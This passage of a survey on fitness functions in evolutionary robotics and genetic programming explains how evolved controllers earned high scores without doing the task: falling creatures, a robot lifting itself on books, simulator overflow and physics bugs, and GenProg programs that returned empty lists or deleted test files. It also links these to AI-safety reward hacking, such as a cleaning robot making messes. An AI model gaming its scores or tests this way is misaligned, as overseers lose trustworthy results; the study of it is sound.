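In the survey's terms, making the radar harder is environmental incremental evolution, while changing the score is functional incremental evolution. *Evolution of a Subsumption Architecture Neurocontroller* contains both kinds of change. At first, the networks' score was their average distance from the correct lamp over 200 time steps, in some trials without obstacles and in others with them. For a later subtask that required learning, the score was the robot's touches of the correct lamp minus its touches of the wrong one over 400 steps.

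The drawback of staging is that every stage has to succeed. If three stages succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 (invented figures), the whole sequence succeeds about half the time. By the earlier formula for repeated runs, a 99% chance of at least one success takes 7 sequences, or 21 stages. If direct evolution succeeds in one run out of ten, it needs 44 runs to reach the same chance. Staging then takes about half as much computation, provided that a stage takes as much as a direct run. If direct evolution succeeds three times in ten, 13 runs are enough and staging takes more computation.

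The designer also has to find a sequence of stages that leads to the goal. Nelson and colleagues warn that this amounts to planning the route of the search, which may be impractical for a difficult task.

Barlow then transferred evolved controllers to EvBot II, a small wheeled robot, with a loudspeaker playing a tone in place of the radar and a microphone array in place of the radar sensor. The robot drove to the loudspeaker and circled it. This is a useful test of whether the steering works with a real, imprecise direction sensor, but it gives little evidence about flying, since a wheeled robot doesn't have to bank to turn and can't stall. Barlow left tests on real aircraft to future work.

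### One program or several

People had used reinforcement learning to make a robot push boxes before they used GP for it. Sridhar Mahadevan and Jonathan Connell divided the job into three behaviours (finding a box, pushing it and getting unstuck) and gave each its own reward. In 1992 Koza and James Rice used GP to evolve a single program for a simulated robot that had to move a box from the middle of an irregular room to a wall. They scored the outcome with a sum of the form

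F = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

where d₁ is the distance between the box and the nearest wall at the end of the first trial, d₂ the same for the second, and so on, with a different starting position each time. A lower sum is better. The score contains nothing about finding the box or getting unstuck, but it avoids the bootstrap problem because a random program that happens to nudge the box towards a wall beats one that never touches it.

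GP produced a working program. Koza and Rice argued that reinforcement learning needed considerable human knowledge and intervention, whereas GP came closer to having the computer solve the problem from a statement of the goal. Pilat and Oppacher call this a good comparison of the two techniques, but it only addresses how much a person had to design. Koza and Rice compared GP with published results for reinforcement learning and did not run both methods under the same conditions, so the comparison can't show which method learns faster.

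Lee gave a simulated Khepera a harder version of the task. The robot had to find a box in a walled arena and push it to a place marked by a lamp. The Khepera is round and touches the box at a single point, so the box tends to slide and rotate. The robot also has to get to the side of the box farthest from the lamp before it pushes.

Lee divided the job into three behaviours and evolved each with GP. Two further evolved programs, called arbitrators, read the sensors and select which behaviour runs. All five programs had penalties, so lower is better:

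| Program | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Push the box | Sum over time of a × (1 − front sensor reading) + b × (1 − forward speed) + c × difference in wheel speeds |
| Circle the box | Sum over time of a × (side sensor reading's distance from a fixed value) + b × (1 − forward speed) |
| Explore | a × (1 − proportion of squares visited) + b × (1 − average speed) |
| First arbitrator: push or circle | Sum over time of the distance between box and lamp |
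| Second arbitrator: explore, or use the first arbitrator | The same sum, starting when the robot finds the box |

The penalties for pushing and circling depend on the details of the robot's movements, while those for the arbitrators depend only on where the box is. The behaviours below an arbitrator are finished before it evolves and stay fixed while it does. Even a random arbitrator may therefore move the box, so selection has differences in fitness to act on from the start.

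The penalties also influenced the final behaviour in small ways. The first arbitrator's penalty grows on every step that the box is away from the lamp. Once the box reached the lamp, the evolved arbitrator kept the robot circling the box, which stopped it from pushing the box away. The second arbitrator's penalty starts only when the robot finds the box, so a slow search is not penalised.

Lee ran each experiment ten times, with two populations of 50 programs. The behaviours evolved for 50 generations and the arbitrators for 100. This approach consistently produced controllers that could do the whole task. For comparison, Lee tried to evolve a single program with access to all the sensors, using the same final penalty and settings as for the arbitrators, but these runs failed.

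The comparison favours the divided system in one respect, the number of candidate programs tested. Its three behaviours evolved for 50 generations each and its two arbitrators for 100 each, which makes 35,000 candidates at 100 programs per generation. The single program had 100 generations, or 10,000 candidates. It might have done better with a longer run, but Lee's explanation that the space of possible programs grows exponentially with the size of the controller suggests the run would have had to be much longer. Koza and Rice's success with a single program doesn't contradict the result, because their task allowed the box to end up at any wall.

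Lee's published comparison ran entirely in simulation. Lee (1997), in *Evolving Robots*, had already used a physical Khepera robot to test the arbitrator for pushing a box towards a light. That test used a newly evolved circling behaviour and a light detector mounted on top of the robot.

*Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment in which several robots with neural networks had to herd another robot that played a sheep. Networks evolved separately for each robot did better when the task could be split into parts that required substantially different skills. Otherwise, a single network shared by all the robots did better because it was more general.

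Lee decided in advance that circling the box would be useful, and evolution determined when the system would do it. The design used five penalties with seven weights in total, and Lee chose the weights for pushing by running preliminary tests. Sofge and colleagues repeat the roboticist Maja Matarić's point that evolution can replace hand-coding only if it reduces the total effort of programmers and designers. They add that evolved controllers at the time were often so simple that a carefully hand-written program could easily beat them.

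## Behaviour that raises the score without doing the task

When Wolff's simulated biped earned its score with a last-moment leap, the simulator and the scoring code were working as written. The fault was in scoring by final distance, which is a poor guide to whether a robot walked. Wolff also took part in one of the best-known cases of this behaviour in a real robot.

### A robot with wings

Augustsson, Wolff and Nordin (2002), in *Creation of a Learning, Flying Robot by Means of Evolution*, used GP to search for a way for a robot to flap its flat wings. The robot, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, had no built-in knowledge of how to use them. The researchers had little choice but to use real hardware, because GP needs thousands of trials and, even in 2005, accurately simulating one time step of the air around a flapping wing could take several hours.

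I. M. Esperto (2002), in *I believe I can fly*, shared a press report of the experiment with a pilots' forum. According to that report, a computer sent the robot 20 random instructions per second, each producing a small movement, and the robot learned the principles of flying in three hours. At that rate, three hours allows 216,000 instructions, or 5,400 trials if each trial lasted two seconds (an invented figure).

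A winged robot was meant to fly, or at least produce lift, and programs were scored on how well they raised it. By the usual account, the first programs to score well didn't flap the wings. Some stood the robot on its wing tips, and others pulled it up on books that happened to be nearby. Later programs flapped effectively, but the robot never got off the ground by flying.

Upward movement is a good sign of lift only if the robot's wings push against nothing but air. Someone picturing a bird takes that for granted, but a sensor that measures how far the robot has risen gives the same reading whether air, a table or a book supports the weight. On a physical robot, anything within reach can affect the score, including objects such as books that nobody meant to be part of the experiment.

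A person in the room could see at once that the robot was standing on its wing tips, which the score alone would not have revealed. Clearing the table stops the robot from using the books to raise its score. Standing on the wing tips may not have needed a new measure, since a search can abandon a loophole if doing the real task scores higher. Standing up gives the robot one push, while a good flapping motion gives a push with every stroke, so flapping programs eventually win if the score adds up the pushes over a trial.

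The experiment is well documented. *Evolving Physically Simulated Flying Creatures for Efficient Cruising* (Shim and Kim, 2006) cites it as a case of learning on a real robot, and Augustsson and colleagues won a best-paper award for it at GECCO, a major conference on evolutionary computation. But the story of the wing tips and the books circulates mostly as an anecdote, without figures for how many programs behaved this way or for how long.

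### Creatures that fell over

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video, shows simulated animals made of rectangular blocks swimming, walking, jumping and competing for a green cube. A genetic algorithm with populations of several hundred evolved each creature's body together with the network that controlled its joints. The network's nodes could add, compare, remember or oscillate, so it looked more like a program than most neural networks do, but the method was not GP.

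*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such stories with Sims among its co-authors, describes his early attempts to evolve walking. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movements. The creatures instead became tall and rigid, and fell over at the start of the trial. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

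A little geometry explains why this paid. If a rigid pole of height h topples without sliding, its centre ends up h/2 away from where it started. Over a trial of T seconds, its average speed is therefore

h / (2 × T)

In a ten-second trial, a pole 10 units tall that falls over averages 0.5 units per second, and one 20 units tall averages 1. A mutation that lengthens one block raises the score immediately, and further lengthening raises it again. Walking does not raise the score until several joints move in a workable order, and even then a slow walker scores lower than a tall pole.

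Sims kept the speed measure but changed the trial, letting each body settle before scoring began so that any creature that was going to fall would already have done so. When he later evolved creatures to compete for a cube, he let gravity pull each body into a stable position before its control network switched on. He also started every creature behind a slanting plane, which forced taller ones to begin further back. These changes removed the advantage of falling without banning tall bodies. After Sims had also dealt with errors in the simulated physics, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that did not depend on falling or on those errors.

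### Two measures of a jump

Peter Krčah bred creatures in a different simulator to jump as high as possible. His *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008) presents a method for evolving bodies together with neural networks, which he probably used for the jumpers. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the trial. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well without ever moving, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

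Krčah then measured how high above the ground a creature raised whichever of its blocks had started lowest, so a motionless tower scored nothing. In the next experiments, some very tall creatures appeared to jump almost ten times as high as before. Krčah watched them and found that each was a long thin pole with a head made of a few large blocks. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air. This lifted the block that had started lowest far above the ground without a jump.

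Three invented creatures show how the two measures compare, together with a third that Krčah might have used. All scores are in centimetres.

| Creature | Peak height of centre of gravity | Peak height of the block that started lowest | Peak height of whichever block is lowest at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Motionless tower, 60 cm tall | 30 | 0 | 0 |
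| Somersaulting pole, 60 cm tall, heavy head | 50 | About 60 | Close to 0 |

The third measure is

score = max over time (min over blocks (height of block))

Krčah's third measure rises above zero only when every part of the body is off the ground at once, which is close to what people mean by a jump. His second measure follows one particular block, which stands for the whole body only as long as the creature stays upright. It excluded towers, as he had designed it to, but nobody had checked it against a somersaulting pole because nobody had seen one yet. The third measure might be exploitable too, for example by a body that starts the trial slightly above the ground.

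A penalty for the unwanted behaviour can be hard to weight against the main reward. *Emergent Morphology* describes simulated creatures that evolved under a fixed reward for locomotion and extra terms for how they treated their heads. Every population got better at moving, but in some the creatures swung their heads wildly to shift their weight, or used them as feet. The experimenter tried different weightings for the head terms and found the right ones hard to choose, partly because they depended on the creature's joints, the length of the trial and the physical model.

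### Goals and touches in robot soccer

Sean Luke and colleagues at the University of Maryland used GP to evolve a team of software players for the simulation league of the 1997 RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. They scored teams by the goals in matches against each other, a measure that the rules of soccer already supply. In early teams, all the players ran after the ball, but in later ones some stayed back to defend. The team beat two hand-written opponents at the competition, which is good evidence that a score with almost no built-in guidance on how to play can work if the opponents improve along with the team.

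A score that counts only goals can bring back the bootstrap problem, so designers may want to add points for something easier, such as touching the ball. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell reported that when David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded touching the ball, their agent stayed beside it and vibrated, touching it as often as it could.

Even a small bonus for touching the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring goals, so it is unsurprising that agents evolve to touch it repeatedly. If a goal earns 1 point and a touch earns 0.01, an agent that touches the ball five times a second for ten minutes earns 30 points from 3,000 touches, as much as a team would earn by scoring 30 goals.

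It is uncertain whether evolution produced the vibrating agent. Ng, Harada and Russell heard the story privately from Andre and Teller, and described it in reinforcement learning terms in a paper on that subject. But Andre and Teller also evolved a soccer team with GP for the 1998 RoboCup. The story is therefore evidence about rewards for partial progress in general, but it may not be evidence about GP.

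Ng, Harada and Russell proposed paying for changes in the agent's situation instead of for events. The designer gives every situation a value Φ, for example 1 when the agent has the ball and 0 when it doesn't. The extra reward for each step is the value after the step minus the value before it. (The full version also includes a factor that makes later rewards count for less.) Gaining the ball earns a point and losing it costs a point, so over a whole trial the extra rewards add up to

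Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The agent gains at most 1 point, however often it touches the ball and lets it go. In reinforcement learning, the agent still benefits from the separate rewards during the trial, but ordinary GP uses only their total, which now depends solely on how the trial began and ended. The remedy stops the agent from raising its score through repeated touches, but it also removes most of the help that rewarding touches was meant to give the search.

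### Surprising ways of doing the task

Some behaviour that looks like an exploit is a good solution. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage to its legs or motors. They first evolved many different gaits in simulation. The damaged robot then needed less than two minutes to find one that still worked.

Cully's team used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best example found for each, rather than looking for a single best individual. Here the cells depended on how much of the time each of the robot's six feet touched the ground, and the score within a cell was speed. If each foot's share of contact falls into one of five bands, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The team expected the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground to stay empty. The algorithm filled it with a gait in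 which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The measure did not fail here, because the team wanted fast gaits that used the feet in different ways, and the robot moved quickly without using them. Such a gait could even be useful to a robot with broken feet, although success in simulation doesn't prove that it would work on the real machine. The same movement would be an exploit if the robot had to carry a camera on its back and the designer had left the camera out of the score.

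The elbow walk also depended on the evaluator ignoring the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over before its foot contact was measured. Cully's team used this delay to study the steady part of each gait, although Sims had used a similar one to remove an exploit.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici got an equally odd result with small physical robots that had to drive to a light. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and neuroevolution set the strengths of the connections between them. They wanted to know whether evolution would find a well-known design by Valentino Braitenberg, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. If the light is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the robot swings towards the light.

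Some of the evolved robots backed into the light while facing the dark. Others spun towards it in loops. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning had several advantages, though it looks inefficient. It still worked at high motor speeds, where Braitenberg's design could not adjust quickly enough. It was also less sensitive to differences between individual robots, and a spinning robot was less likely to get stuck in a corner. Spinning was a legitimate solution because the task was to reach the light, and in some respects it was a better one, but a score for driving smoothly forward would have excluded it.

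Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved groups of robots that earned points for finding food and avoiding poison, both marked by red lights that looked alike from a distance. The robots could also switch on blue lights. In some runs, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to light up at the poison. In others, robots lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where their rivals couldn't see the light. The experimenters had expected competing robots to keep their lights off. The robots used other methods, but they were still doing what the score was supposed to reward.

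Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, to follow a trail of nutrients and stop at its end. The organisms lost points for stepping off the trail but could not sense where it ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping after a fixed number. Lehman and colleagues list this among the valid solutions, which is fair if the task was to follow this trail, but a fixed count is of little use if the task was to follow trails of any length.

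### Why the search reaches loopholes first

Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution can often exploit a gap in a measure more easily than it can do what the designer wanted. For example, a tall body can fall over without the limbs and timing needed to walk. The same explanation fits spinning, although spinning is not an exploit. Watson and Ficici showed that an extremely large share of the possible connection strengths produced spinning, while only a tiny share produced Braitenberg's design, which needed a delicate balance.

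The effect is easy to calculate if the search simply tries random candidates. Suppose a fraction a of all candidates exploit a loophole and a fraction b do the task. The chance that an exploit turns up first is

a / (a + b)

If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit and one in 100,000 does the task, random sampling will find an exploit first about 99% of the time. This calculation ignores how good either solution is. Unlike random sampling, evolution can build up a solution in steps, but the steps often favour the loophole too. For creatures that grew tall and fell over instead of walking, each increase in height earned more points, whereas the early steps towards walking may earn none.

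If doing the task can score higher than the exploit, a better program may still appear and take over, as in the usual story of the winged robot. But the exploit's descendants may have filled the population by then, and a crude first attempt at the task will score lower than a refined exploit. If the exploit can score higher than the task, as in Krčah's second experiment, a longer run only improves the exploit.

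This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Among these cases, the experimenters examined how common the competing solutions were only for the robots that drove to a light. In the others, the conclusion that the loophole was simpler is based partly on the fact that evolution found it. A proper test would require sampling many random creatures and counting how many fall far and how many walk.

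This happens partly because a score omits requirements that experts consider too obvious to mention. Two examples from the collection show this, though neither involves agents. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that beat two earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them. Both cases used the specification that people in the field were used to, which had never needed to exclude such results because no expert would propose them.

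### How much the anecdotes can prove

The organisers of the collection asked for stories on mailing lists about digital evolution, a term that covers GP, neuroevolution and several related methods. They received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected story became a co-author. Lehman and colleagues published the final version in *Artificial Life* in 2020 and describe the accounts as first-hand and fact-checked.

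That makes the collection much better evidence than conference stories, which change as they spread. In some retellings, Sims stopped his creatures from falling by limiting their height, but the account he co-signed describes a settling period. The collection shows that exploits happen in many laboratories and with many kinds of individual. For several exploits, it also describes the fitness measure, the behaviour and the fix in enough detail to check the reasoning.

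The 90 stories collected through the mailing lists can't establish how often exploits happen, because nobody knows how many experiments the people on those lists had carried out. Ninety stories would mean about one for every 11 experiments if there were 1,000 experiments, but fewer than one in 1,100 if there were 100,000. Not all of the 90 can have been exploits, either, since the published stories also include valid solutions, evolved art, resemblances to living things and software bugs.

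The collection could make exploits seem stranger or rarer than they are. The organisers wanted a "greatest hits" selection, which favours strange, funny and easily explained stories over, say, an exploit that raised a score by 5% and took a week to find. Researchers also usually fix a bad measure and publish only the final experiment, so most exploits probably go unrecorded. Lehman and colleagues believe that digital evolution probably surprises people most often because of a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. This is the informed opinion of many experienced practitioners, but they didn't measure how often it happens. A laboratory could do so by recording every fitness function it tries and the reason for each change.

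The collection contains little evidence about GP controllers. Lehman and colleagues describe only one of its examples of bad fitness functions as GP, and that one concerns the repair of faulty software. Sims evolved bodies and networks together, and Krčah probably did too. The best examples of GP programs that controlled an agent and scored well for the wrong reason are Wolff's leaping biped and, less certainly, the winged robot. The other cases are still relevant because the explanation of loopholes applies to both programs and networks, but they can't show whether GP is more or less prone to exploits than related methods.

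### From fitness functions to AI safety

Lehman, the collection's first author, later connected these stories with AI safety research. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) takes a list of five safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues and considers how each would arise if GP or neuroevolution produced the controller of an office-cleaning robot. One of the problems is reward hacking, the list's name for specification gaming. If the robot earns points for every mess it cleans up, it can score well by making messes to clean up.

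Lehman distinguishes reward hacking from a negative side effect, where the robot does the task but causes damage that the score ignores. Breaking a vase while cleaning an office is a side effect, whereas tipping over a plant pot to have more soil to collect is reward hacking. Evolutionary experiments rarely show side effects because the simulated rooms contain nothing to break. An experimenter who has seen only such rooms may therefore underestimate the damage that the same fitness function would permit in a real office.

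Lehman argues for taking reward hacking seriously partly because the problem is so widespread outside computing. Economists have studied for decades how hard it is to write incentives that people can't undermine. A colonial programme in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for rat tails, and people began to farm rats. Lehman concludes that incentives are generally difficult to design and that people are habitually overconfident in their ability to design them.

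The usual remedy in evolutionary computation is to change the fitness function after seeing absurd behaviour and run the search again, as Krčah did. In a simulator this takes time and effort, but on a robot that works among people, the absurd behaviour can do harm before anyone corrects it. The remedy also works only for faults that somebody notices. Krčah's figures looked excellent, and he noticed the fault only when he watched the creatures.

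Lehman mainly proposes putting human judgement back into the search. In interactive evolution, people choose the parents, as the users of Picbreeder did. Someone who watched Sims's creatures topple would presumably not have bred from them. But a modest run of 500 programs over 50 generations, at 20 seconds per program, would take 139 hours of continuous attention, and Lehman acknowledges that people tire of the work.

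One way to reduce the load is to train a model on a limited number of human judgements and let it score the remaining candidates. Another is to guide the search with demonstrations of acceptable behaviour or advice from people. Lehman also mentions penalising changes to the environment, and accepting a good enough score instead of seeking the highest possible one. Both are meant to limit side effects, but accepting a good enough score is also relevant to exploits. If Sims had treated every speed above a moderate level as equally good, the tallest creatures would have had no advantage over shorter ones. But a creature just tall enough to reach that level by falling would still have received the full score.

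Human judgement can fail in the same way as a formula. Lehman gives the example of a cleaning robot that people rate after a quick glance at the room, which can score well by hiding the dirt under a rug. A model of human preferences adds its own errors, and selection among thousands of candidates will favour those that the model overrates. Checking a few high scorers carefully and feeding the results back into the model should help, which is why Lehman is interested in methods that automatically select candidates for careful testing.

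The chapter presents these as directions for research and doesn't test them on the exploits in the collection. One of its more practical suggestions is to use evolution to search for a wide variety of situations in which a finished controller behaves badly. Heather Goldsby and Betty Cheng had already combined GP with novelty search to probe the hidden behaviour of a robot's navigation system and of a car's automatic door locks. Another practical suggestion is to add hazards to the standard tasks. A maze could contain deep holes or fragile objects, so that a controller that reaches the goal by a destructive route can be distinguished from one that gets there safely.

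## Errors in simulators and scoring code

Krčah's simulator measured his jumping creatures correctly, but he had chosen the wrong height to measure. An evaluator can also contain an error that makes it calculate a sensible measure incorrectly. A controller that triggers the error gets an undeserved score. In one such case, the controller was a program, evolved by GP, that set the brakes for landing aircraft.

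### Braking an aircraft

Robert Feldt wanted several programs that did the same job but failed on different inputs. A system that has to be very reliable can run such programs and take a majority vote, so that one program's mistake does no harm. Paying separate teams to write them is expensive, and the teams often make similar mistakes. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Feldt used GP to produce the programs instead, changing the primitive set and other settings between runs to make them differ.

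The aircraft lands on a runway and hooks onto a cable, which pulls tape off two drums. Brakes on the drums slow the aircraft. Every 10 m of cable, the controller receives the length already rolled out and the drum's turning speed, and sets the brake pressure for the next 10 m. The aircraft can weigh between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and arrive at 30 to 100 m/s, as long as its energy is at most 88.1 million joules. The controller doesn't receive the mass, so it has to respond to how quickly the aircraft is slowing down.

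The evaluator checked four requirements:

| Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Stop close to a target distance, before the tape runs out | 335 m of tape |
| Don't overload the cable or tape | 360 kN |
| Don't slow the pilot down too sharply | 2.8 g |
| Don't overload the aircraft's hook | Varies with mass and speed |

The evaluator penalized a program up to 1,000 points for breaking a requirement, or 2,000 for the pilot's deceleration in some runs. It summed the four penalties over all landings, so a perfect program scored 0. If the aircraft ran past 335 m, the program received 800 penalty points, plus up to 200 more in proportion to the aircraft's speed at that point. The speed penalty avoided the bootstrap problem, because a program that had nearly stopped the aircraft scored better than one that had never braked.

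Half of the settings also had a small penalty for stopping away from the target, which *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) gives as 275 m. The penalty fell steadily from 30 points at either end of the tape to 0 at the target. A stop at 305 m, halfway between the target and the end of the tape, therefore received a 15-point penalty.

### A force too large to store

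According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected evolution to need many generations for this task, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, and they worked even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator. The error was in how it calculated the force when the aircraft's hook attaches to the cable. If the force was too large a number for the computer to store, the calculation overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. The program then got a perfect score for a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft, because the simulator had recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

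Suppose, for example, that a simulator stores force as a whole number of 10-newton units in 16 bits. Sixteen bits can hold the numbers from 0 to 65,535, so at 65,536 the stored number starts again from 0.

| True force | Units of 10 N | Number stored | Recorded force | Within 360 kN? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kN | 30,000 | 30,000 | 300 kN | Yes |
| 400 kN | 40,000 | 40,000 | 400 kN | No |
| 655.36 kN | 65,536 | 0 | 0 kN | Yes |
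| 700 kN | 70,000 | 4,464 | 44.64 kN | Yes |

A braking force of 655.36 kN would slow a 10-tonne aircraft at 6.7 g, more than twice the pilot's limit, but the evaluator's 16-bit value would overflow to zero. Cable force, hook force and deceleration all rise with braking force, so a single false zero can clear three of the four penalties. The programmer might reasonably have thought 16 bits were enough, since they cover nearly twice the permitted force.

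The published account leaves part of the mechanism unexplained. With no force on it, the aircraft would have run past 335 m and the program would have received the overrun penalty. The simulator must therefore have slowed the aircraft while recording little or no force, at least at the critical moments. The story's title also calls the error a floating-point overflow. In the usual floating-point format for numbers with fractions, a number that is too large becomes "infinity" instead of rolling over. A zero can still appear later, for instance when the program divides a number by that infinity.

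### The published experiment

Lehman and colleagues date the overflow to 1997 and place the brakes on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's papers are slightly later and describe a runway. *Generating Multiple Diverse Software Versions with Genetic Programming* (Feldt, 1998), a conference paper from August, outlined the experimental set-up. The main article followed in December with results, and it doesn't mention an overflow. If the 1997 date is right, Feldt probably found the overflow in early trials and corrected it before the runs he published. The story comes from Lehman and colleagues' account, which appeared about twenty years after the event, although Feldt is one of its co-authors.

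For the December article, Feldt ran GP five times with each of 16 combinations of settings, for a total of 80 runs. Each run evolved 1,000 programs over 200 generations, with every program scored on 25 simulated landings. This required up to 5 million landings per run and 400 million in total, and the 80 runs took five days. He then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings, spread evenly over the permitted masses and speeds. A landing counted as a failure if it broke any limit.

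| Program | Failures in 10,000 landings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 80 | 392 | 96.1% |
| Average | 1,299 | 87.0% |
| Worst of the 80 | 3,609 | 63.9% |

Even the best program failed in about one landing in 25, an unacceptable rate for a real brake. Feldt concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

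With light, fast aircraft, the programs mostly failed by braking too sharply for the pilot, probably because they made poor use of the information in the readings about the aircraft's mass. With the heaviest and fastest aircraft, they either overloaded the hook or braked too weakly at first and ran out of tape. On 22 of the 10,000 landings, 79 of the 80 programs failed, but there was no landing on which all 80 failed. The programs ranged from 17 to 459 nodes, and the correlation between size and number of failures was only 0.05.

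These results suggest that the overflow exploit did not occur in the published runs. Many of the recorded failures were for excessive force or deceleration, which the overflow would have hidden, and the scores were far from perfect.

The 10,000 landings were a good test of whether a program could handle aircraft it had not met during evolution, but they could not reveal errors in the simulator, because Feldt used the same simulator for evolution and for the test landings. A program that exploited an overflow during evolution would have kept exploiting it in all 10,000 landings. Feldt warned that the evaluator is "a single point of failure" for the whole method, because every program evolves against it.

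Majority voting doesn't protect against these errors either. Voting helps when one program errs and the other two don't. Feldt tried all 120 ways of combining three of his ten best programs, and in 41 of them the vote failed less often than the best of its three members, with the largest improvement from 559 failures to 444. But three programs that evolved with the same faulty force calculation could all make the same mistake, which voting would not correct.

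### Free energy

Simulated physics contains errors even when every line of code works as its author intended, because a computer has to calculate motion in separate steps. The simplest technique, the Euler method, assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each step of length Δt:

new position = position + speed × Δt

new speed = speed + acceleration × Δt

This is nearly true if the step is short and the motion is slow. For a weight that bounces on a spring without friction, one can calculate the error exactly. The weight's energy should never change, but each step multiplies it by

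1 + (2π × f × Δt)²

where f is the number of bounces per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy over a simulated second, which few people would notice. A weight that bounces ten times a second ends the same second with about 51 times the energy it had at the start.

Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement. When Sims evolved creatures to swim, however, some twitched small parts of their bodies very quickly. Errors built up much as they do in a simulated spring, and they drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. His jumpers used a separate error in the code that handles collisions. If two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. The swimmers and jumpers came from the same kind of genetic algorithm as the creatures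 that fell over.

Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem when they evolved soft robots built from small cells. They evolved networks that determined which material went where in a robot's body, so this was neuroevolution and not GP. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted its time step to the number of cells in the body. It used short steps for bodies with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable, and long steps for bodies with few.

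The robots evolved to have only a few cells. In one long time step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out. A cell moving down at 1 m/s, for example, can sink 1 mm in a step of a thousandth of a second, but 1 cm in a step of a hundredth. If the upward push grows in proportion to the depth, as it does for a compressed spring, sinking ten times as deep releases a hundred times the energy. Robots that repeatedly gained this energy vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

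Cheney's team strengthened the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum number of cells and changed how the simulator chose its time step. The original rule may have been adequate for any body a person would have designed, but it let a robot's shape determine how accurately the simulator tested it, and selection favoured the shapes it tested least accurately.

### Games

Game software is convenient for evaluating controllers because it comes with rules, physics and often a score. Its programmers tested it with human players, who try far fewer strange sequences of moves than an evolutionary run does.

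In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players train a squad of robots by neuroevolution while the game runs. A player can put walls around the robots to teach them to get past obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb over the walls because of a little-known bug in NERO's commercial physics software. After the developers dealt with the bug, the robots learned to go around the walls.

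A team at the University of Freiburg evolved neural networks to play the Atari game Q\*bert with evolution strategies, a method that here made many small random changes to a network's weights. One network lured an enemy into jumping off the platform along with the player's character. The game awarded points for the enemy's death but, because of a bug, didn't take away a life, so the network could repeat the trick until the trial reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

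Another network completed the first level of Q\*bert in a particular sequence, after which the game failed to move on to the next. The platforms blinked, the character hopped about with no obvious purpose, and the score rose rapidly. This raised the best known result for a learned player from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's own counter resets to zero after 99,999, so the final display left out most of the points. The developers of the original Q\*bert, which was a different version, had not known about this bug.

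A score of nearly a million is a misleading measure of how well a method learns to play Q\*bert, though it is debatable whether anything was wrong with how the networks played. Human players also try to raise the score, and one who found the blinking platforms in an arcade would surely have stayed there.

If a candidate earns its score by beating opponents, the opponents are also part of the evaluator, so their bugs are bugs in the evaluator. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network, evolved with a method called SANE, that could choose squares at almost any distance. It won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The other programs expanded the board they held in memory to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.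 A board a million squares on each side needs a terabyte of memory even at one byte per square.

### Tests that a broken program can pass

GenProg uses GP to repair faulty software. It changes the code of an existing program and scores each variant by the number of human-written tests it passes. The repaired programs don't control agents, but GenProg scores them with ordinary test code, and the scoring code for a robot can contain the same kinds of mistake.

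In one trial, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, roughly like this:

```
for each pair of neighbours in the output:
    if the first is larger than the second: fail
if no pair has failed: pass
```

GenProg produced a sorting program that always returned an empty list. This passed because the test checked only whether neighbouring numbers were in order, and an empty list has none. A list that repeats one number would pass too. To exclude both, the test must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, which most people would consider part of sorting.

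Another experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files, and the comparison code gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. The deletion raised every other program's score too, so reading the code of one of the "perfect" programs might have revealed nothing suspicious. Giving every program its own copy of the files and counting a missing file as a failure would prevent this.

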